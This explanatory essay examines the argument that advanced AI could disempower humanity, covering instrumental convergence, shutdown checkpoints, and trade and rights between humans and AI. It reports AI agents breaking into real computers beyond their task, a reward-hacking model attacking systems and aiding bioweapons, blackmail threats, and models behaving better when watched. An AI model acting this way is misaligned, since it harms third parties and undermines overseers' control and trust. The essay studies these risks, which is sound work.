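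Defenders of the second species argument reply that differences between humans are tiny compared with the one they have in mind. Nearly all the men in the Swedish study had the same kind of brain and had gone to similar schools. Height likewise doesn't predict well which professional basketball player will be the best, because they are nearly all tall, but it would matter a great deal in a match against six-year-olds. This is a fair reason not to treat the study as a refutation, but it also means that human careers can't support the second step. The gap between humans and other animals is large, but that comparison mixes intelligence with accumulated culture. Chess is useful because the gap between the programs and the best humans is both large and measured, though it is only a game.

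### Speed, numbers and coordination

Many defenders also appeal to advantages other than quality of thought. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no more intelligent than humans could be enough to defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it could run many copies. If training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces.

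The number of copies depends heavily on the figures assumed. If training took 10^26 operations, the same calculation would give about 30,000 copies, although the company could buy more computers and might find ways to run each copy with less computing power. Karnofsky expected that copies working together against humans could earn or steal money, recruit human allies and build up equipment somewhere safe. The third step of the argument covers whether they would want to.

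Karnofsky's argument avoids the objection that extra intelligence stops helping, because it doesn't depend on any. It also changes the gorilla comparison, because gorillas face a species that is both more intelligent and far more numerous, and on his account the numbers alone might be enough to endanger them.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists other advantages of digital minds. They can take in and produce information faster than humans, hold more in working memory, and be copied with their memories as well as their design. Identical copies can also directly share what they learn. According to the paper, AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count, and any limit will probably come from diminishing returns to computing power. Graves had made a similar case with an example from medicine. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20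 years has 100,000 consultations, about as many as Britain's National Health Service has in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from a year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. Unlike a doctor, though, a system that only reads records can't ask a patient another question or try a different drug.

The chess results give some idea of how much speed matters. If an AI thinks much faster than people do, the people are in effect playing blitz, and Kaufman's estimate for rook odds suggests that this alone could lower their rating by hundreds of points. People can reduce this disadvantage by making important decisions slowly, for example by requiring a delay before anyone can transfer a large sum or change a critical system, but this helps only with decisions that go through them.

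Cegłowski objected that intelligence belongs to whole civilisations. He said that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make microchips again. Graves answered that a server farm would be like several villages of Einsteins, all able to start from everything humans have written and to share each new insight at once. His reply addresses the lack of colleagues and books, but not the lack of factories. A million Einsteins on the island would still have to find ore, build furnaces and wait for experiments to finish.

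### Uneven intelligence

Cegłowski doubts that intelligence is a single quantity, like the speed of a processor, that engineers can simply increase. He says human intelligence may be a trade-off, in which case a much cleverer mind might be worse at something else. Graves replies that the mental abilities that help people with one problem tend to help with others. For instance, people with better working memory do better at almost every demanding task.

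Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that any overall score for intelligence is partly arbitrary, because an intelligent system can have very many goals in very many environments and there is no neutral way to weight them. They call human abilities "familiar" and those of AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman skill at some tasks with mistakes that few humans would make. An image classifier may correctly recognise thousands of objects but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. For the same reason, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system is good at anything else.

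Even on their argument, a system that was better than humans at practically everything would rank above them, however anyone weighted the tasks. Bostrom defines superintelligence this way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely.

If they are right, the second step only needs a system that is better at the abilities that bring power, not at everything. Cegłowski quotes Bostrom's list of what an AI would have to master to take over the world, which includes strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technological research. A system could be superhuman at all of these and still be bad at ordinary tasks such as folding laundry. People who were waiting for it to match humans at those tasks would then recognise the danger too late.

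Uneven abilities could also help humans, as they did in the board game Go. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any professional. He slowly surrounded one large group of its stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere, and it failed to respond until the group was lost. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to look for one, which took more than a million games against KataGo. Developers can search an AI system for weaknesses in the same way while they control it, but nobody would get a million practice attempts against one that had already escaped.

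## Whether AI systems would have aims of their own

The chess engine Leela can beat a grandmaster after giving up a rook, but it has no goals beyond the board. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun both argue that far more capable AI could be like this too. In their view, intelligence helps to reach goals but doesn't supply them. The wish to dominate is separate from intelligence, and it evolved in some social animals because individuals who rose in rank left more descendants. Orangutans are clever, but they live mostly alone and, unlike male chimpanzees, don't band together to take over a group. The engineers who build AI systems have no reason to give them a wish to dominate.

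The comparison between humans and gorillas can't show by itself that intelligence brings ambition, because humans, who have both, are only one species. But most people who worry about AI already accept that intelligence doesn't determine goals, which Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. He concludes from it that intelligence doesn't bring kindness either. He also thinks that an AI with no drive to dominate might still seek power, because power would help it achieve its other goals.

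### Tools, agents and species

A tool, such as a calculator or a route planner, gives its output and stops, and a person decides what to do next. An agent has goals and beliefs about the world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A species is a population whose members reproduce and pass on their traits, so over many generations natural selection favours traits that help them survive.

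The second species argument depends on AI systems being agents, but they don't have to be a species. A single system that ran a country's ports could seize them if that served one of its goals, even though it had no ancestors or offspring. If AI were only a tool, it could still do great harm, but the harm would come from the aims of the people using it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li seems to see AI as only a tool. In Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026), a CNN report, she describes it as a powerful tool that is double-edged like any other.

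Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends partly on how people use it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that a language model isn't much of an agent on its own. But a developer can put it inside a program that asks it for a plan, carries out the plan and feeds back the results, and the system as a whole behaves like an agent. Companies have a strong reason to build such systems, because an AI that can finish a job by itself can replace paid work.

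### How an ordinary task could lead to seeking power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final aims would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro developed it between 2008 and 2012. Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

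Suppose the robot assigns 100 points to a delivered coffee and none to a failure, and that somebody switches it off on the way on one trip in twenty. Its expected score is 95 points if it sets out as usual and 100 if it first disables its off switch. A robot that always chooses the plan with the highest expected score will disable the switch because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

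A robot that is switched off cannot deliver coffee, letters or medicine, so staying switched on is useful for almost any task. Money, information and computing power are similarly useful. Protecting the goal itself is useful too, because a robot whose goal is to deliver coffee will deliver less of it if someone reprograms it to bring tea.

The result changes if the robot also cares about something else. If it loses 10 points for disobeying its owners, disabling the switch leaves it with 90, and it does better to leave the switch alone. But if people switched it off on half its trips, obeying would earn it only 50 points on average, and it would disable the switch despite the penalty. So what an agent will do depends on what else it values and how much it stands to gain, as well as on the usefulness of power.

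### What Tarsney proves

Tarsney examines how much of the thesis holds for an agent whose goals are completely unknown. He gives the agent random goals, so it is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, and assumes it always chooses the option with the best expected result. He defines power as the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that the agent can bring about.

Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms, one with tea and coffee and the other with tea, coffee and juice. If each drink is equally likely to be its favourite, then one time in three it wants juice and enters the second room. Otherwise both rooms have its favourite, and it picks one at random. It therefore chooses the room with more options two times in three. Tarsney proves results of this kind for four ways of comparing the power of two positions, A and B.

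| A gives more power than B if | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| A offers everything B offers, and something more | It is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| A extends what B offers in every direction | It almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers a matching range of options and more, though the outcomes may be different ones | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A offers a matching range and extends it in every direction, though the outcomes may be different ones | It is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

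These results support the thesis, but real choices rarely have this form, because taking one option usually closes off others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one to one in two, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in six.

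An agent that likes every outcome except one will prefer to rule out the bad one, because it is then certain to be satisfied. If it made a good outcome more likely instead, its chance would be five in six. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer to make that one more likely, because this gives it a chance of one in two, compared with one in three if it ruled out another outcome. Nobody can say which position gives more power without knowing something about what the agent wants.

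This problem mostly disappears when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is valuable whatever the agent's goals are, so most agents would take it unless the drawbacks were very large or they already expected to do well without it. But in a world of many competing powers, seeking power is risky and closes off attractive options such as a quiet life. Tarsney thinks that in such a world, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do.

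The second and third steps of the argument are therefore connected. The more power an advantage in intelligence brings, the more able an AI system would be to control everyone else, and the more reason it would have to try.

Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems have random goals. He notes that developers might reliably give them values that keep them from seeking power, or values good enough that their power would do no harm. One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce another's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, an agent that seeks power will usually have to take some from the others.

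### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help agents reach many goals. He argues that it doesn't follow that they would pursue power, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. His objection amounts to asking why the coffee robot's penalty for disobedience should be so small.

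The usual answer is that AI systems will be misaligned, but Thorstad replies that misalignment could mean almost anything. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would have reason to fear it. The argument works only if AI systems place far too little value on human control, or value something else so much that it outweighs everything humans care about.

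Thorstad discusses an example from Russell in which a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. He put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and gave the right moral reasons. He argues that language models have learned a good deal about human values, so developers don't have to write down a perfect instruction.

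A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do during a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business, although the model had earlier called the practice unethical.

Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. If we swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, the agent does better by staying switched on under most of the resulting goals, because it can then visit more states.

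Thorstad imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it counts sheep. By the same reasoning, most goals would now favour Dreamland, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But an intelligent agent would presumably see that Dreamland was little different from being shut down. If so, counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

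Thorstad also objects to assuming that an agent might easily have had the goals you get by swapping the values it places on different outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her, and swapping those two values on paper doesn't show that he could easily have become a robber. This seems right about Thorstad, but he got his values from evolution and years of living with other people, and it isn't clear that training does the same for an AI system.

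Tarsney and Thorstad contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. Tarsney works out what to expect of an agent when we know nothing about its goals, while Thorstad argues that we know something about the goals of AI systems because people train them. They differ more over how much evidence is enough. Tarsney writes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad thinks a claim as strong as the disempowerment of humanity needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the leading arguments fail.

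### Gorillas did not design humans

The best reason to doubt the comparison with gorillas is that people choose what an AI system learns from and which behaviour its training rewards. They can also test it, go back to an earlier version or decide not to release it. If gorillas had bred humans for gentleness over many generations, and had been able to stop at any stage, gorillas might be in a very different position today.

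*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of this objection called the checkpoints argument, that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence before it threatened humanity. Besides the chances Richards and colleagues described, such as not automating the whole economy, people could decline to build it or switch it off. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether, if an AI tried to wipe people out, they wouldn't notice and turn the computers off.

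Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, because it could get resources without permission, copy itself elsewhere and prepare for attempts to shut it down. This reply assumes that the system already has hostile aims and enormous abilities. It shows why people shouldn't rely on an off switch in that case, but gives no reason to expect hostile aims.

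They think the decision whether to build such a system is a more promising checkpoint. To use it, people would have to recognise that a system is dangerous before finishing it, and then agree not to finish it. AI models have sometimes developed abilities that no one predicted, and researchers still understand little of what happens inside the models. As for agreement, no leading AI company joined the pause that Russell and others called for in 2023.

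There are also many stages between a harmless system and a superintelligence, and developers sometimes stop at them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company threw away three days of a model's training in February because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, during which it flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

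The same document shows how these checks can fail. By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use. The company now says it wants a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, which suggests it doesn't think one company's caution is enough.

### Training and the aims behind behaviour

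A second reply to the design objection is that training acts on what a system does, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent did well, and nothing in its behaviour at that stage revealed that it had also learned to value the keys themselves. When the researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

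Thorstad answers that this was a very simple system, and that a model trained on nearly all of human knowledge would understand why hoarding keys is a mistake. It probably would, but it might still do something similar if its training had rewarded that.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large model on 80 tasks in which it could cheat, all taken from the company's real training. Afterwards, in simulated security tests, the model attacked systems it had no permission to touch to steal the answers. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Without this training, the same model never made unauthorised attacks.

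However, the cheating model behaved well when no grader was involved, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or win rewards beyond its current task. So the training had given it an unwanted but narrow aim. Ordinary tests of the model's behaviour gave little hint that anything was wrong, so people who rely on such tests could miss an aim like this.

Training can also pass on human attitudes that AI systems didn't evolve. Claude threatened blackmail in earlier tests by Anthropic. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, and said it had removed the behaviour completely from newer models. This weakens the argument from evolution, because a system with no evolved drive to survive can learn from human writing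 to act as if it had one. The reported fix also supports Pinker and LeCun's view that people can shape what AI systems do.

### Agents that overstepped in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a test environment. The agent was supposed to be working on a security problem, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it spent five days breaking into outside computers to get into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to its test. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. Anthropic later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

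In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had to find a piece of hidden information belonging to a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the three cases Anthropic examined closely, the models behaved quite differently from one another.

- An unreleased research model wrongly concluded that it was working in a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran the test from points along the way, the model usually carried on attacking.
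- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Making the evidence clearer changed little, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

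Anthropic first said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed. It now blames recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no evidence that the agents had goals beyond the task, cooperated with each other or tried to avoid oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate.

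The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a similar case, in which a model faced a task that was impossible because the testers had set it up wrongly. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. In October Anthropic reported a series of similar but less serious incidents on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* says that the company describes most of them as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

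Some models have also shown signs of aims other than finishing a task. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models that acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. These cases are closer to what the third step describes, but the goals were still much smaller than the long-term, large-scale ones in the claim that Richard Ngo trusted least.

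### Finishing a task or pursuing power

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the incidents. In Egan's report, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the agents "amoral" and said they were just trying to complete their goals. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expected systems to have "more complex intentions" as they became smarter. Goertzel's description fits the evidence better so far, but Hinton was talking about future systems.

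Newer models behave better in tests. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Before every harmful action, the newer models had correctly written that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they believed the harm was real.

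A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave better than it otherwise would. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer. This makes good behaviour under observation harder to interpret, although the model's answers were also inconsistent in other ways.

An agent that wanted power for its own sake would probably gather more access than its task required, keep that access afterwards and hide what it had done. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. But an agent planning far ahead would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to need to, so observing it while it was weak might not reveal whether it wanted power.

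An agent that only wants to finish its task may still be unsafe. The models that broke into other organisations' computers did not need to value access for itself, because access helped them find the answer. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it happened in systems that had learned from human writing what people value. Such an agent has no reason to want more power once the job is done, which limits the harm from a short security exercise but not from a task that never ends, such as running a country's ports.

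## Indifference, conflict and trade between unequal parties

An AI system that ran a country's ports could do harm without disliking anyone. Suppose its task was to move as much cargo as possible, and the best place for a new terminal was a fishing town. It would clear the town to move more cargo, just as it would dredge the harbour.

Harris used ants to explain this kind of danger in the talk where he retold the alien message. He said that people don't hate ants and sometimes take care to step over them, but "annihilate them without a qualm" when putting up a building. He worried that machines much more competent than humans, conscious or not, could treat humans with similar disregard.

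Gorillas have suffered because farmers in central Africa clear forest to grow food, and because they get caught in wire snares that hunters set for antelope. Most of these farmers and hunters have nothing against gorillas. AI Impacts points out that when humans and other animals want to use the same land, humans usually get their way.

Ants are doing well. Biologists estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion of them, or some 2.5 million for every person. A building site kills the colonies underneath it but doesn't affect the rest. Indifference can therefore cause harm without malice, but it doesn't always do so.

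### When indifference does harm

Indifference seems to be most dangerous when three things are true at once:

- Both parties need the same thing, such as land, food or energy.
- The weaker party can't make harm costly, for example by fighting back, hiding or multiplying.
- The stronger party doesn't value the weaker one, either as something useful or for its own sake.

Gorillas, rats and dogs all compete with humans for something, but they differ on the other two conditions.

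| Animal | Shared need | Can it make harm costly? | Do humans value it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Land | Barely | Some people do, a great deal | Endangered, but recovering where people guard them |
| Rats | Food and shelter | Yes, by hiding and breeding fast | Hardly | Common almost everywhere |
| Dogs | Food and space | Barely | Yes | Hundreds of millions, mostly dependent on people |

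Gorillas do best where people value them. Tourists in Rwanda pay $1,500 to spend an hour with a family of mountain gorillas, which gives the government a reason to protect the forest. Grauer's gorillas in eastern Congo get few tourists, and their population fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to fewer than 7,000.

People are openly hostile to rats, which survive because killing them all costs more than putting up with some. Where people have been willing to pay, they have kept rats out or removed them. The Canadian province of Alberta has kept almost all rats out since the 1950s by patrolling its eastern border. On the island of South Georgia, helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait, and by 2018 the island was free of rats for the first time in more than two centuries.

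Dogs couldn't stop people from harming them, but people like their company and use them for work. As with farmed chickens, though, being numerous doesn't ensure that dogs are treated well. Breeders have given bulldogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe.

### Would AI cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them?

In a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued that a misaligned AGI was highly unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humanity. He thought it would more likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, because powerful parties with different goals usually settle into one of these relationships.

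His examples of cooperation include bees, which humans could wipe out but protect because they pollinate crops. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, probably because the monkeys make it easier to catch rodents and the wolves keep other predators away. His example of avoidance is that divers swim away from jellyfish and don't try to exterminate them. Criminal gangs and rival companies also tend to look for new markets before they try to destroy each other, because a desperate opponent can do a lot of damage. Most relationships between species, however, are like the one between humans and plankton, which humans hardly notice.

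Brennan-Marquez admits that indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species, and that an AGI with a sufficiently strange project could ruin humanity by accident. But he sees no reason why greater intelligence would make such outcomes more common. The abilities that would make it easier for an AGI to destroy humans would also make it easier to avoid them or work with them.

In each of his reassuring cases, at least one of the three conditions fails. Humans value bees. They have little use for the open water where jellyfish live, and chasing jellyfish would be expensive. Plankton need almost nothing that people are trying to take. Whether AI would leave humans alone depends on how much humans resemble these species. Humans live on much of the best land and control the power stations, mines and chip factories that an ambitious AI would want. In that respect they are more like the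 large animals that lived where people wanted to hunt and farm, many of which died out.

Counting relationships also makes the record look better than it is. Most pairs of species never compete for anything, so it isn't surprising that few end in disaster. Brennan-Marquez also uses a demanding definition of catastrophe. He counts humans and mosquitoes as a case of stable avoidance, although people kill enormous numbers of mosquitoes, because mosquitoes survive as a group. By that standard, an AI that killed a billion people and left the rest alone would not have caused a catastrophe.

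### What changes as the gap grows

A growing capability gap affects the three conditions differently. It weakens the protection that comes from being hard to kill, as happened to the rats of South Georgia once people had helicopters and better poison. Brennan-Marquez points out that a cornered opponent can do a lot of damage. This is a good reason for rivals of similar strength to be cautious, but it matters less as the stronger side's methods improve.

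A more capable AI might not compete with humans for the same resources, since it could get its energy from sources that they don't use, such as fusion or solar panels in space. But as humans became more capable, they found uses for more of the Earth, including oil fields and seabeds that earlier generations left alone. An AI whose goal has no natural limit could use both the new sources and the ones humans rely on.

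Being useful also protects the weaker party less once the stronger one can build a substitute. Affection doesn't have to fade when that happens. People guard mountain gorillas partly because they care about them, and richer countries can more easily afford this kind of protection.

Some people hope that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would spare Earth because it would give up very little by doing so, since only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is a tiny share of his fortune. A reader replied that Yudkowsky should have addressed the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a superintelligence might care about humans a little. If sparing people takes so small a sacrifice, a little care could be enough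 to save them. But the small sacrifice doesn't help if the AI doesn't care at all, and it is hard to predict whether training will produce even a little care.

### Comparative advantage

According to the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. This gives economists a reason to expect cooperation even when the parties don't care about each other.

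*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates comparative advantage with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either one, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. With the energy it uses to make one video, the AI could make four hamburgers, whereas the person could make only one. So although the AI is better at making videos, it gives up more hamburgers to make one. If the person trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10, compared with each making what they receive.

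| What each wants | Energy used without trade | Energy used with trade |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants two hamburgers | 20,000 joules | 10,000 joules, to make one video |
| The AI wants one video | 20 joules | 10 joules, to make two hamburgers |

By trading, each party gives up half as much for the other's product as it would to make that product itself. Both would gain at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video. This would hold even if the AI became a million times more efficient at both tasks, provided it still had to give up four hamburgers to make one video.

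The theory assumes that each side keeps what it owns. In this example the trade saves the AI 10 joules. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it would gain as much as it would from a thousand trades, enough to make 500 videos. Trading with the other party is better than ignoring them, but it may be much less profitable than robbing them.

Even when nobody steals anything, the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory when cars replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull as much as ever, but tractors did the same work for less. Farmers might still have hired a horse at some price, but that price no longer covered its hay. At the peak, about a quarter of the country's cropland had grown feed for these animals,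 and farmers could now use it for something else.

People are in a better position than horses because they own land and savings, and many can vote for a government that will support them. They can live without a wage as long as others respect their property and voting rights, but comparative advantage can't explain why others would respect those rights. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* thought the theory applies in a world of narrow AI tools, but not once an AGI can do whole jobs for much less than any human could.

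### Why people don't trade with ants

Trading also takes resources. If the AI had to spend more than 10 joules explaining what kind of cat video it wanted and checking the result, it would do better to make the video itself.

Grace (2023), an AI researcher who also wrote most of the AI Impacts page on the second species argument, thinks costs like these explain why people don't trade with ants. Grace argues that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes, looking for leaks in walls or keeping other insects off crops, and that people can't force them to do it. Grace therefore rejects the usual explanation, which is that ants have nothing to offer and that people could simply take anything they did have.

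She estimates what the ants' cleaning would be worth. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar, so she guesses that a colony would work for $5. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram animal, it moves about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in the United States cost about $35 an hour.

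In Grace's view, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise them anything in return, and ants may not have the memory to keep a promise. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. Humans and AI can already talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

Her calculation leaves out the cost of supervising a million cleaners, but the main point holds. People do use ants when they can get the result without communicating with them. Farmers in southern China have put ants' nests in their orange trees to control pests since about the fourth century.

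Ants can do many things that humans can't, but Grace concedes that humans may at some point have no such skills to offer AI. She thinks that even an unskilled creature can make itself useful by getting out of the way. This may be the most realistic bargain for a much weaker party, but it only works if that party has somewhere else to go. Humans have no other planet to live on, so they couldn't move away as ants can when they leave a kitchen for the garden.

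### Rights as a reason for peace

Even when both sides would gain from peace, each may attack because it expects the other to. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that present law puts humans and AI in this position. They write that an AI system is its owner's property, and that an owner who finds the system's goals are wrong will want to retrain it or switch it off. Like the robot told to fetch coffee, the system then has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Their model assigns illustrative numbers to the outcomes.

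| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more points by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides can't escape it by signing a peace treaty, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to punish it.

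Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. Courts can enforce small bargains even if they can't enforce a peace treaty. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power that it could use as it liked. In the model, each such trade earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

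They would not give AI systems every human right. A right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private could quickly make AI systems much more powerful, or make it harder for people to judge how powerful they were. They also think that a right not to be shut down would achieve little on its own. Humans would give something up and get nothing in return, so AI systems would expect humans to withdraw the right.

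The model is too favourable to peace in at least two ways. First, it counts a point gained after a thousand trades the same as a point gained today. Salib and Goldstein write that if the parties preferred earlier gains, they would just need more trades, but that is true only if the preference is very weak. If each trade is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3,000 points.

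The model also ends when one side wins, so it leaves out what the winner could produce afterwards. A victorious AI would keep its own abilities and take over everything humans had owned. It would gain more from peace only if trading with humans brought it more than it could produce with their resources. That is plausible while AI needs people to build and repair its machines, but much less plausible once robots can do the work more cheaply.

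War has costs that trade doesn't, and these leave room for a deal even between very unequal parties. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. Now suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that destroys only 1%. It can expect about 98% from fighting, and humans about 1%. A deal can still leave both better off, but only if humans get less than about 2%. In an economy that AI had made vastly richer, 2% might be plenty, though it would leave humans with very little control over the rest.

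In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might prolong the bargain with a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources valuable to AI if AI took over. This would restore some of the deterrent against harming humans, provided the AI couldn't disable the system first.

### How long would the terms last?

Salib and Goldstein accept much of the objection that peaceful terms between humans and AI systems would last only while both sides need them. They say that an AI powerful enough to win a conflict with almost no losses, and with no use for human labour, would have no incentive to keep the peace. They also think that rights make no difference for AI systems weak enough to control. Their proposal to give AI systems rights therefore matters mainly in the period between these two stages.

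They expect that period to last longer than most people think. An AI that could copy itself wouldn't be short of time, but it might be short of computer chips. For example, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers could always use more chips, because there are infinitely many primes. Any chips it used to control repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes. It might therefore pay people to look after its servers, even if it were much better at the job, because people don't need chips to live and so are cheap to employ.

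But people do need energy. If electricity were the scarce resource, the AI would do its own repairs, because robots would use less of it than humans do. Salib and Goldstein write that the AI would then have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion, and be short of chips instead. So whether people could earn a living might depend on which resource was scarce.

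An agreement can also collapse early because the parties expect it to end. If humans believed that AI would soon be strong enough to ignore the agreement, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win, and AI would have a reason to expect an attack. Salib and Goldstein compare this situation with the rise of Athens, which alarmed Sparta and led it to war. They argue that trade weakens the incentive to attack because both sides gain by continuing to trade.

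There is evidence that trade makes peace more likely. The political economist Saumitra Jha found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading with each other. He attributes this partly to Muslim traders having offered services that Hindus couldn't easily copy or seize. His explanation supports the idea that trade can keep the peace, but also the objection that it may not protect a party that is easy to replace.

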